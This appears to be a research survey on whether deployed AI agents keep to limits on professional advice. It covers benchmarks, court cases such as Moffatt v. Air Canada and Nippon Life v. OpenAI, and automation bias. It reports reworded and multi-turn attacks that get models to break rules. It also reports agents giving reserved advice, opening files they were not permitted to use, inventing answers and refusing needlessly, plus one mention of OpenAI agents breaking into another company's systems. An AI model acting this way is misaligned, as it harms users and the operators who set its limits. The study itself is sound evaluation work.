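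The assistant needs no tool to give advice, estimate a value or interpret a rule. It can simply write "I would take the $390,000." Taking away its sales data may make matters worse, since the model can still produce a price from its training, only a less accurate one. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) collects situations in which agents tend to make things up. In one, called out-of-scope queries, someone asks the agent a question that fits the conversation but lies beyond its task. In the paper's example, an agent has to get a colleague's approval to delete several code repositories. When someone asks it a question it has no information to answer, it confidently replies "1-2 weeks".

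Negotiation falls in between. Software can block a formal offer, but the assistant can still reveal the seller's likely price by telling a buyer, "I think she'd accept $400,000." The developer could restore a hard limit by letting the assistant choose only among replies that the broker has approved. That would stop it from valuing anything, but it would also remove most of what makes a language model useful. For the reserved judgements, firms therefore depend heavily on measures that work most of the time, so their failure rate matters.

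### OffTopicEval

In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) measured how well a system prompt alone keeps a model to a narrow job. They wrote prompts for 21 single-purpose agents, including a clinic scheduler, a bank helper and a human-resources helper. Each prompt set out what the agent should do, what it must refuse and how to reply to out-of-scope requests, with examples. They then tested 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download, in all 21 roles.

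Each agent received 50 in-scope questions, which three people had checked, and 3,351 out-of-scope ones. The out-of-scope questions came from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions on academic and professional subjects, so the clinic scheduler might get an algebra problem. Each appeared in a plain form and in a form that a language model had reworded to look like part of the agent's job while still asking for the same thing. The researchers repeated the test in Chinese and Hindi.

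The paper highlights three large models, Llama-3.3 70B, Qwen-3 235B and Gemma-3 27B, which on average answered 12.24% of the plain questions instead of refusing. It gives their failure rate on reworded questions as 70.72%, but that is how many percentage points their refusal rate fell when the questions were reworded. By the paper's own results, the failure rate was 82.96%. The twelve models in its main comparison answered about 30% of the plain questions and 74% of the reworded ones.

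The overall score combines both kinds of error. Let *A* be the percentage of proper questions that the agent accepts, and *R* the average of its two refusal rates, plain and reworded. The score is the harmonic mean of the two:

*S* = 2 × *A* × *R* / (*A* + *R*)

An agent that accepts everything or refuses everything scores zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 50. Qwen-3 235B accepted 99.05% of proper questions and refused 99.32% of the plain out-of-scope questions and 28.70% of the reworded ones. Its average refusal rate is therefore *R* = (99.32 + 28.70) / 2 = 64.01, and its score is *S* = 2 × 99.05 × 64.01 / (99.05 + 64.01) = 77.77.

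| Model | Proper questions accepted (%) | Plain out-of-scope refused (%) | Reworded out-of-scope refused (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.05 | 99.32 | 28.70 | 77.77 |
| Mistral 24B | 73.14 | 99.91 | 76.44 | 79.96 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.62 | 69.73 | 4.21 | 53.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.81 | 95.14 | 95.24 | 97.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.76 | 99.90 | 99.19 | 97.09 |
| GPT-5 | 99.05 | 98.38 | 63.35 | 89.04 |
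| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.90 | 7.90 | 77.96 | 60.05 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.76 | 97.62 | 92.68 | 77.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.67 | 98.86 | 37.32 | 79.90 |

Models with similar overall scores can make different kinds of errors. Qwen-3 235B and Mistral 24B score about two points apart, but Qwen answered 71% of the reworded questions, while Mistral refused more than a quarter of the proper ones. A firm that fears lawsuits and a firm that fears losing customers should therefore choose different models.

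The last six rows are closed models, which their makers offer only as a service. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did well on all three measures, so the task was feasible in 2025. The cheaper models from the same companies did not do well on all three. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused reworded questions far more often than plain ones, the reverse of the usual pattern.

Step-by-step reasoning did not reliably help models refuse out-of-scope questions. In English, Qwen-3 versions that reason before answering refused an average of 50% of plain out-of-scope questions, compared with 74% for those that answer directly. Lei and colleagues suspect that a chain of reasoning gives the model more chances to justify accepting a question. But two sizes refused more reworded questions when they reasoned, 93% against 24% for the 30B model and 49% against 9% for the 4B model.

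The researchers tried two remedies that need no training, both of which add a line after the user's message. The first tells the model to consult its system prompt before answering. The second tells it to reduce the question to its simplest form before answering, which tends to remove the disguise. The first raised Llama-3.3 70B's score by 41 points and the second raised it by 23, the largest gains among the five open models tested in English. Gemma-3 27B's score fell under both remedies, and GPT-5 gained about three points from either. Activation steering, which the researchers tested on two agents and three small models, added between 3 and 17 points.

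Lei and colleagues argue that an agent that answers a forbidden but harmless question has lost control of its role, and may be open to costly mistakes like the one that took Air Canada to a tribunal over its chatbot. But such answers are weak evidence of how an agent will handle riskier requests. An algebra problem tests whether a clinic scheduler notices that a request is outside its subject, while the requests that matter most to an estate agency stay on the subject and ask for a forbidden kind of answer. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) describes a more realistic case, in which a user asks an assistant meant to explain a clinical research platform's settings to recommend a treatment. Answering could breach the rules even if the answer is correct. OffTopicEval has no such cases, and newer models have since replaced most of those it tested.

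### Borderline advice

Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, built a test from 65 court decisions about people who had given legal help without a licence, in areas such as immigration, foreclosure and family law. They turned each decision into a conversation in which a client tells her story and makes three requests for the kind of help that the court had reserved for lawyers. They ran these conversations on 23 models from 2023 to 2026 and collected 26,910 answers. Another language model sorted the answers using criteria drawn from each judge's reasoning, but it agreed with the two human annotators less well than they agreed with each other.

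By this count, 58.4% of the answers contained legal advice. The researchers describe no instruction to withhold such advice, so the figure is closer to the starting rate for a firm that rents a model and writes no rule. It does not measure how often models break a limit. A rule would probably lower the rate considerably, judging by what Varshney and colleagues found for single requests.

Llama 3.3 70B gave legal advice in 20.3% of its answers, the lowest rate of the 23 models. But it refused only 4.21% of OffTopicEval's reworded exam questions, so ranking models by those refusals would have put it near the bottom.

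Newer models gave advice more often. Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, did so 35.6 percentage points more often than Claude Haiku 4.5, from October 2025. Escher and colleagues link the difference to a change in Anthropic's written policy for its models, though the two models probably also differ in size and design. If the researchers are right, a firm's limit can become harder to maintain when its supplier changes the model, even if the firm leaves its system prompt unchanged.

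### Agents with a company rulebook

A single request can involve several rules. In *Beyond Single-Policy*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined 1,000 human-labelled exchanges with deployed chatbots and found that 47.6% involved more than one of the company's policies. Errors were about three times as common in those exchanges. To study the problem in a controlled setting, they generated rulebooks for 30 imaginary companies and 900 requests that each touched at least two rules. In one, a customer asks about lunch options for someone with diabetes. Under the company's rules, a correct answer describes the products but gives no personal medical advice.

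Five models from 2025 and 2026 made errors in 2.4% to 4.2% of cases when each rule came up separately, and in 15.9% to 49.3% of cases when one request combined the rules. GPT-5.5 did best and DeepSeek-V3.2 worst. For most models, the hardest requests were those that required the chatbot to check something first, such as the customer's identity, and the models often answered before checking. They also refused whole requests even when only part of them was off limits.

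The nine models in the full comparison had an average error rate of 33.1%, but the researchers had designed the requests to be difficult. When a model wrote test requests straight from the rulebooks, without the researchers' method for finding hard combinations, the error rate was 4%. The rate for ordinary requests is probably between the two. The automatic judge missed 30% of the errors that people found, so the true rates on these requests are likely higher. The researchers also put 30 such requests to each of three city chatbots, in Tampa, Denver and Seabrook, and counted 44 errors in 90 answers.

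The judge's results suggest that screening classifiers will perform poorly in live agents. The judge caught 69.6% of the errors when it had a short list of what that particular answer had to include and avoid, but 26.1% when it had the company's whole rulebook instead. A classifier in a live agent usually has to work from the rulebook, since nobody has written a list for a question the client has just typed. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) likewise found that a statement of what the user had authorised helped checkers, although those statements came from the test's answer key.

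Agents that change bookings or issue refunds have to follow the rules every time. *PolicyGuard* (2026) reports results from an airline customer-service test that counts a task as passed only if the agent succeeds in all four attempts. GPT 5.4 passed about 46% of tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 72%. If all tasks were equally hard, 46% would mean a success rate of about 82% on a single attempt (0.82⁴ ≈ 0.45). The agents made mistakes both on requests they should have refused and on changes they should have made.

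*PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, as customer-service agents under a written policy. A language model played customers of different temperaments across 132 cases. In the main group of 14 models, 12 reached the correct decision in 91% to 97% of conversations. Completing a case also required the prescribed look-ups, the matching action and the right ending, and completion rates in the group ranged from 22.7% to 94.1%. The most common fault was a skipped look-up, nearly always one that would not have changed the decision.

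Escalation can fail when the customer leaves before the agent has finished the required steps. In 34 of the cases, the policy required the agent to refuse, take a callback number and notify a manager. The models completed 71.6% of these conversations with a neutral customer, but 47.7% with a customer who gives up easily. That customer said "never mind" at the refusal, before the agent had taken the number. Similarly, a seller who hears that the assistant can't value her house may leave before it offers a call with the broker.

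Persistent customers caused the opposite error. After the agent had approved and carried out a request, one type of customer asked why the problem had arisen. The agent then passed the customer to a manager, which the policy did not provide for, in 31.2% of these conversations, compared with 3.8% of those with a neutral customer.

Choosing the most capable model does not ensure that an agent stays within its limits either. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on security tasks and found that more capable models were not consistently better at keeping to the stated scope.

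### Long conversations

An agent's limits may weaken as a conversation gets longer. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found significant drift from the original instructions within eight rounds of conversation. The suggested explanation is that the system prompt makes up a shrinking share of the text the model processes, so later material gradually outweighs it.

More recent measurements suggest a slow decline. *SEQUOR* (2026) found that over 50-turn conversations, models complied less and less even with a single instruction given in the first turn. In several set-ups, compliance fell by at most 12% and was still fairly high at the end. Models did worse when new instructions kept arriving. In *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026), adherence under pressure levelled off after the second turn. These studies mostly concern general constraints on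 a conversation, not bans on professional advice.

Whether an agent keeps to company policy seems to depend more on what the user does than on how long the conversation runs. Varshney and colleagues placed two to four permitted questions before a forbidden one. Five of the six models broke the policy no more often than when the forbidden question came alone, while the small Llama model's rate rose from 3.9% to 7.9%. The researchers then had an automated opponent press each rule over up to seven turns and in up to five different ways. Depending on the model, at least one attempt got it to break the rule for 25% to 84% of the rules. Someone with an ordinary question will not press like this, but someone who badly wants an answer may do a mild version of it.

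An agent that answers one question it should have refused can also become more likely to answer others. Lei and colleagues let their human-resources agent answer one reworded question and then asked it others. Llama-3.3 70B's refusal rate for reworded questions in this role fell from 68.92% to 2.79%, and Qwen-3 30B's fell from 94.89% to 69.54%. This is probably because the improper answer becomes part of the text the model continues from. If so, a firm that detects a breach should end or reset the conversation rather than just delete the answer from the user's screen.

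Disclaimers have disappeared from one generation of models to the next, and referrals also become less common within a conversation. Escher and colleagues found that 22 of their 23 models recommended a lawyer or legal aid less often in the second answer than in the first, typically by 12.6 percentage points. The rate did not change significantly from the second answer to the third.

Designers can counter drift by repeating the limit or by storing it separately from the conversation. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) describes a system with a separate store for instructions. When its designers removed the store, the score for following instructions dropped from 8.18 to 1.95. *DIAL* (2026) reports that the effect of steering a model towards a chosen concept weakened over ten turns, even though the steering applied throughout. When the researchers restated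 the concept in every turn, combining the prompt with steering preserved it best.

Agents that carry out long tasks with tools have a similar problem. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) audited every step such agents took in 210 tasks across eight fields, including finance, healthcare and legal compliance. Violations accumulated as the runs grew longer, and some agents that delivered a correct result had opened files they had no permission to use. The researchers concluded that the design of the software around an agent limits how safe it can be. A longer run gives an agent more chances to use a tool that its instructions forbid, unless the developer has removed the tool.

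### The cost of tighter limits

The usual objection to tighter limits is that they add needless refusals. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a test of agents that use tools, calls these over-refusals and separates them from refusals that a policy or an approval requirement justifies. In OffTopicEval, Lei and colleagues measured acceptance of proper questions before and after each remedy, which makes it possible to quantify the tradeoff between tighter limits and needless refusals.

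Take again 1,000 requests, of which 50 are out of scope, and suppose that all 50 come in the reworded form. The rates that Lei and colleagues measured then give these results:

| Model and remedy | Improper answers avoided | Needless refusals added | Needless refusals per improper answer avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B, policy restated | 41 | 13 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5, question restated | 6 | 6 | 1.1 |
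| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, question restated | 17 | 140 | 8.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, policy restated | 28 | 381 | 13.5 |

Restating the policy barely reduced Llama-3.3 70B's acceptance of proper questions, but it cut Flash-Lite's from 96.67% to 56.57%. A broker who considers one improper answer as harmful as 19 needless refusals would accept all four trade-offs, but one who considers it only as harmful as ten would reject the last.

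Assuming that every out-of-scope request is disguised makes the remedies look better. Flash-Lite refused 98.86% of plain out-of-scope questions without them. If all 50 requests were plain, restating the policy would prevent only about 0.5 improper answers while adding 381 needless refusals. Most sellers who want to know what their house is worth will simply ask. The firm needs to know how its clients phrase these requests before it can judge whether a stricter prompt is worthwhile.

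The objection is right about some remedies on some models, but a strict limit can leave legitimate requests almost untouched. Claude Opus 4.1 accepted 99.81% of proper questions while refusing about 95% of both kinds of out-of-scope question. Adding a line that restated the policy raised Mistral 24B's acceptance of proper questions in English from 73% to 80%, and the model also refused more out-of-scope questions. In Chinese, the same added line cut its acceptance of proper questions from 75% to 30%, so a firm that tested the change only in English would have missed that the agent now refused most proper questions in Chinese.

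## Reported failures and court cases

Controlled tests yield error rates, but nobody loses money in them. Court cases, regulators' orders and newspaper investigations record what happened when real people relied on answers that an AI agent should have declined to give. These sources can show how a limit fails and who bears the loss, but not how often it fails, because they start from the few conversations that somebody complained or wrote about. Usually only the company that runs the system could count the rest.

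### Air Canada's bereavement fares

On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died that day, asked the support chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the airline did not accept applications after the trip, and the words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page that gave the correct rule. Moffatt bought tickets from Vancouver to Toronto and back, applied for the refund within a week, and argued with the airline by email through the winter.

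The dispute went to British Columbia's small-claims tribunal, the Civil Resolution Tribunal. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated it as a case of negligent misrepresentation. A claimant must show that the company owed a duty of care and carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that the claimant reasonably relied on the statement and lost money. Air Canada owed the duty because it was selling Moffatt a service.

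Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything there, whether on a fixed page or in a chatbot's reply. The link to the correct page did not excuse the airline, because Rivers saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another or know which part to trust. The airline also relied on terms in its tariff but never gave the tribunal a copy.

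Rivers awarded C$650.88, the difference he calculated between what Moffatt had paid and the bereavement fare. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. A year earlier, an Air Canada employee had admitted that the chatbot used "misleading words" and told Moffatt that the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Business Law Today points out that other judges are free to disagree with the decision because it came from a tribunal, not a court. They may well agree with it, though, because the reasoning applies ordinary rules about careless statements and doesn't depend on a new theory of AI.

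A scope restriction would probably not have prevented the Air Canada chatbot's error. Moffatt asked what a published policy said, and the chatbot answered incorrectly. Almost all of the rules on unlicensed assistants would treat that answer as information rather than advice. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, but the exchange took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may have been an older, scripted kind.

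### New York City's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in 2023, using Microsoft's cloud platform, to give business owners information about running a business there. While the city was promoting the chatbot, Kevin Kim, its commissioner for small business services, mentioned the Air Canada case in a panel discussion and said, "That can't happen to government," according to The Markup (2024), a news site that investigates technology. A co-founder of Nuvalence, a company that worked on the chatbot, recalled that Kim's team always asked, "How do we get to yes?", and wanted to work through concerns without letting them slow the project down.

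Reporters from The Markup and the local news site THE CITY tested the chatbot in 2024. According to Vice, it advised landlords on how to discriminate against tenants who pay with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy, and told business owners they could take a share of their workers' tips. New York law forbids both. Because the reporters chose questions whose answers they could check, their tests show that the chatbot could be badly wrong on basic points, but not how often it was wrong on the questions owners usually asked. The tests of the Tampa, Denver and Seabrook chatbots have the same weakness.

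The city left the chatbot running. Its page already warned that answers might be wrong, and officials strengthened a notice that the answers were not legal advice. Julia Stoyanovich, a professor at New York University, called the city's approach "reckless and irresponsible" in NYU Tandon's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*. An owner who asks a government website whether he may take tips wants to know what the law allows, so a warning that the reply is not legal advice leaves him without an answer he can use.

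No court appears to have ruled on whether the city is responsible for the answers. An owner who followed them could have faced a penalty. Ignorance of the law is rarely a defence, so he would have had to persuade a court that trusting an official website excused him.

Mayor Eric Adams, who introduced the chatbot, defended it by predicting that improvements would make it the best of its kind, according to TechRadar. It was still running when his successor, Zohran Mamdani, took office on 1 January 2026. Mamdani announced that month that he would end it, calling it "functionally unusable" and citing its cost of about half a million dollars as an example of waste while explaining a $12 billion budget gap. The Markup (2026) reported on 30 January that his office had no date yet for taking it down, but Vice reported that he had shut it down. The decision to close the chatbot came nearly two years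 after the tests were published.

### DoNotPay's "robot lawyer"

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to a service that drafted legal documents and gave legal advice, and advertised it as "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission charged that the service did not live up to this description. The company had not tested whether its documents and advice were as good as a human lawyer's, and had not hired or retained any lawyers to check the quality of its legal features.

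DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the FTC's allegations, according to the ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. The commissioners approved the final order 5–0 on 16 January 2025. It required the company to pay $193,000 and to notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It also prohibited the company from advertising, without sufficient evidence, that the service performs like a real lawyer.

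The order restricts what DoNotPay can claim about its service, as Tennessee's law restricts claims about AI therapy. It does not stop the company from drafting a letter to a landlord or suggesting what to put in one. DoNotPay could call its service a robot lawyer again if it tested the service properly and the results were good. Like other rules on claims, the order does not protect a customer who gets a bad document from a competitor that makes modest claims.

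### Suits over ChatGPT's legal and medical answers

Nippon Life (2026), an American insurer with a Japanese parent, alleges that ChatGPT, which OpenAI offers as a general assistant, practised law. In its complaint, filed in a federal court in Chicago on 4 March 2026, the insurer describes a dispute with Graciela Dela Torre, who had claimed disability benefits for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow. She sued when the payments stopped, then settled in January 2024, giving up all further claims. The court dismissed her case "with prejudice", meaning she could not bring it again.

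A year later she asked her lawyer about reopening the case, and he replied that she couldn't. According to Nippon Life, she uploaded his letter to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. The answer was yes, and she fired him. She then used ChatGPT to draft a motion under a rule that lets federal courts reopen finished cases for reasons such as fraud or new evidence. After the judge refused the motion, she added Nippon Life to a second lawsuit and filed 44 motions and similar requests in it, all written with ChatGPT's help. One filing cited a decision that the insurer could not find under the name and reference given.

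Most of this is allegation. On 13 February 2025, the court found that the settlement was valid and that Dela Torre's "second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit". That ruling concerned her motion and made no finding about OpenAI. The evidence that ChatGPT wrote the filings includes similarities in phrasing, layout and icons. Dela Torre has also described ChatGPT in a filing as a tool for people without a lawyer. Commentary on the case sometimes presents allegations as court findings. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* reports that courts found her dozens of motions to serve no legitimate legal purpose, but in the complaint that description is the insurer's own.

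Nippon Life accuses OpenAI of inducing Dela Torre to break the settlement, helping her abuse the courts, and practising law without a licence. It wants $300,000 for its costs, $10 million in punitive damages, and an order barring OpenAI from practising law in Illinois. Such an order could also affect people with better cases than hers who cannot afford a lawyer.

OpenAI asked the court in May to dismiss the suit, arguing that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law, according to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026). Kalish (2026) sets out the rest of the argument in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*. To be liable for inducing the breach, OpenAI must have known about the settlement and intended her to break it. OpenAI answers that a program that predicts the next words has no knowledge or intent.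 The insurer replies that the defendant is OpenAI, which trained the model and monitors its users' chats. The insurer also cites an OpenAI report that described a model as "hyperfocused" on its goal during an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems.

Kalish accuses OpenAI of inconsistency because it also praises ChatGPT as a tool that widens access to justice. The two positions are compatible, because Norman Dacey's probate book also helped its readers while containing nothing specific to their cases. OpenAI's position is harder to defend because, according to Nippon Life, ChatGPT read one woman's letter from her lawyer and drafted a motion for her case, which no book could do.

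To succeed on its claim of inducing a breach of contract, the insurer must also prove intent, which is much harder to find when no employee took part in the conversation. Moffatt's claim of negligent misrepresentation needed only a careless statement, so Rivers never had to ask what the chatbot or the airline's staff knew. The insurer's claim of unlicensed practice partly avoids the problem of intent but raises the question of whether a company "practises" when its software answers. Kalish notes that Nippon Life relied on an Illinois statute from the mid-1800s that bars unlicensed persons from practising, and left out a 1917 act aimed at corporations, which he considers the more obvious fit. The case was still pending when he wrote on 9 October 2026.

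Before the suit, on 29 October 2025, OpenAI changed its terms to bar users from using its services for tailored advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional is suitably involved. But Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) reported that ChatGPT still drafted contracts on request, and that OpenAI said it had not changed the model's behaviour.

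Nippon Life's experience is little evidence of how people without lawyers generally fare with ChatGPT. Kalish cites two studies that found writing flagged as AI-generated in more than 18% of court filings by people representing themselves, a share that has risen every year since ChatGPT's release. The figure suggests how common it is to use AI for these filings, though detection software makes errors. It doesn't measure how many of the filings were hopeless or how many helped someone with a good claim.

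Several people have brought similar claims about medicine. Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI in July 2026, alleging that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment for symptoms that preceded a life-threatening pulmonary embolism (a blocked lung artery). He argues that this was unlicensed medical practice, while OpenAI says ChatGPT is not intended to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. The parents of a woman with epilepsy who died allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. If the allegation is true, this would be tailored advice, and more dangerous than a bad reading of a lease because the harm could not be reversed.

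Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, alleging that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice (EPIC, *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against the company under their consumer-protection laws. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Iowa's suit alleges ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to harm themselves or others. OpenAI responded that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. California sued in November, alleging deceptive safety claims and risks to the public (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026).

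These state suits are at an early stage, and their claims are still allegations. They cover more than professional advice, and several of the states are at least as concerned about child safety. The eight October suits allege that OpenAI misled the public, a theory similar to the one in the FTC's case against DoNotPay. Such a claim is probably easier to win than one of unlicensed practice, but a victory might not change the medical answers much unless the court also ordered changes to the product.

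### Selling a house with Gemini

Stuart Thompson, a technology journalist at the New York Times, actually did what the seller in the home-selling example tried to do. His article *I tried to sell my house with a chatbot*, reprinted in The Star, describes how he sold a three-bedroom house in New York's Hudson Valley in March 2026 using Google's Gemini instead of an estate agent. Gemini is a general chatbot and didn't belong to an agency, so the limits on agencies' assistants didn't apply to it. Owners don't need a licence to sell their own houses.

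Thompson first asked the chatbot for a description of the house. Over three weeks he asked it hundreds of questions about photographers, staging, the order of the pictures and the jargon in the forms. Once the listing was public, he required buyers' agents to write to him, pasted their messages into the chatbot and sent back its replies. He also had it prepare answers for pushy agents. One agent could not believe that he was an amateur. When he worried that strong interest meant he had priced the house too low, the chatbot replied that he had stumbled on an "accidental strategy" that could bring several offers.

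Three offers came, all well above the asking price. Thompson uploaded them, and the chatbot recommended the most certain one, which was slightly below the highest. The seller in the example wanted the same kind of tailored advice about her $390,000 offer. Thompson thought of asking the buyers to pay their own agent's 2% commission, and the chatbot supported the idea. The buyers agreed almost at once, which saved him more than $12,000. The house sold for about $605,000.

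The chatbot made one serious mistake when it told Thompson to state in the listing that he was offering buyers' agents 0% commission. A 2024 legal settlement forbids this, and it could have exposed him to fines. The chatbot had misinterpreted a rule, but it sounded as confident as it did when its advice was good. Thompson caught the mistake only because Homecoin, the $200 service that published his listing, had flagged it as a common error. He also relied on people for the photographs and the final decisions, and hired a lawyer for the closing.

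Thompson puts his gain at more than $90,000, counting about $36,000 in avoided fees and the amount the house sold for above the asking price. That implies an asking price of about $550,000, which he and his wife had guessed from Zillow before the experiment and the agents they interviewed had accepted with a shrug. FlowingData (2026) reports that he also prompted Gemini for a listing price, but judging from these figures, its valuation seems to have had little effect on the asking price. A low asking price also makes the gain look larger. If he had asked for $600,000 and the house had still sold for the same amount, the same method would have given a gain of about $41,000.

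The saved commission is the more reliable part of the figure. By Thompson's calculation, an agent on a normal commission would have had to sell the house for $643,000 for him to keep as much money. Nobody knows whether an agent could have got that price. Thompson acknowledges that he is paid to be an expert on AI, and that he was selling in a thriving market with no special circumstances. ChatGPT almost ruined the $50 million sale of a New York penthouse, according to the broker Ryan Serhant. That home was much harder to value because, as Fortune (2026) explains, such homes have no close comparisons.

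Thompson would have borne the loss if the advice had been bad, and he notes that a bot has no code of conduct to follow. Thompson himself, rather than a company, gradually widened the chatbot's role through the questions he asked. He came to depend on it more than he had planned and found it almost impossible to decide anything without asking it. He had expected the chatbot to improve his own skills, but "In reality, I was replacing them", he wrote in a passage that FlowingData quotes.

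### Missing limits and disclaimers

| Case | Limit on the system's answers | Who bore responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Moffatt v. Air Canada | None that the airline showed | The airline, by a tribunal's decision |
| MyCity | Only a disclaimer | The city, but only politically |
| DoNotPay | None known; the company advertised the reserved work | The company, by a settlement without admission |
| Nippon Life v. OpenAI | None on legal help in the terms at first, by the insurer's account; later a rule for users | Undecided |
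| Medical and state suits | Mainly statements that ChatGPT does not replace professionals | Undecided |
| Thompson's house | None apparent | The seller |

None of these cases clearly involves an agent that ignored a working limit, but that is only weak evidence that such limits hold. Outsiders rarely see a system prompt, and Air Canada did not describe its chatbot even to the tribunal deciding its case. A company that finds its agent valuing houses against instructions can correct the prompt without telling anyone. The controlled tests are much better evidence of whether limits hold.

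The cases give better evidence of how well disclaimers work. MyCity's notice did not correct its chatbot's wrong answers, and Air Canada was held liable even though its chatbot linked to the correct policy. It is still undecided whether OpenAI's terms will protect it. New York's bill S7263 would bar companies from using the defence that users knew they were talking to a machine.

Limiting what the chatbots could answer would have helped more in some of these cases than in others. If the MyCity chatbot had only quoted and linked to the relevant rule, it would have been less likely to tell landlords that illegal actions were legal. A chatbot that declined to draft motions would have spared Nippon Life much of its expense, but it would also have turned away people with good claims. A limit would have helped less in the Air Canada case, where the chatbot needed an accurate copy of the policy.

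## Theories of why a limited role expands

Most of the chatbots in the reported cases had no working limit on advice. A firm that sets one may still find, a year later, that its agent does things the limit forbids and nobody remembers allowing. Researchers have proposed several causes, and different observations would count against each.

### Function creep

Scholars of surveillance and technology use the term function creep for a system's expansion beyond its original purposes. Hundreds of publications a year use it as a criticism, but Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, found that nobody had explained why some expansions count as function creep and others as innovation. He defines it as a change in what a data-processing system properly does that is "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore open to dispute. The change must be one of kind but look like more of the same.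 Koops objects partly to the new function and partly to people's failure to recognise a change that needs discussion. An agency innovates if it announces that its assistant will now give price ranges, but it is function creep if the assistant moves from listing sales to averaging them without anyone noticing the change, even if both assistants end up quoting the same figure.

This is mostly a definition, but it implies that the expansion goes undebated because it looks like a small increase. Minutes of a meeting where staff recognized that the assistant was about to start valuing houses, and argued about it, would be evidence against that explanation.

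An essay from the AI Now Institute argues that creep is normal for algorithmic systems, not an exception, because the ability to take on new functions is one of their core features. This fits language models well, since they can produce a valuation from the first day. But it doesn't explain why some limits hold.

*Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) distinguishes function creep, in which a system does more than its designers intended, from drift, in which it keeps the same role but leans increasingly towards one side of it. An assistant that only answers questions about leases can drift from quoting clauses to giving verdicts, and a list of its permitted functions would not show the change.

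Permissions can also outlast their purpose. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes failures in which access granted for one purpose gradually came to serve others because nobody renewed, narrowed or withdrew it. One example is Apple's assistant Siri, which users allowed to listen for the words "Hey Siri". A lawsuit alleged that it also captured other conversations and passed the data to advertisers, and Apple paid $95 million to settle without admitting liability. Similarly, a seller might share her calendar with an estate agency's AI assistant so that it can book viewings, and months later it could still see that she has hired a removal firm for May.

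### Reviewers who stop checking

An agent's role can grow while its behaviour stays the same. Suppose an agent drafts house price estimates and a broker approves each one. If the broker starts approving them without reading them, the agent is in effect valuing houses, even though its output is still only a draft under its instructions. Users who approve an agent's actions one by one may also stop checking them.

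The proposed cause is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. Psychologists distinguish it from complacency, which is monitoring a system too little. Parasuraman and Manzey attributed both in 2010 to how people divide their attention, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026).

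*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of mammograms rated correctly from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A hospital would probably soon stop using a product that was wrong 30% of the time, so these figures don't carry over directly to ordinary practice.

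Training does not remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. The physicians could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations on six written cases, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Those given recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and the rest scored 84.9%.

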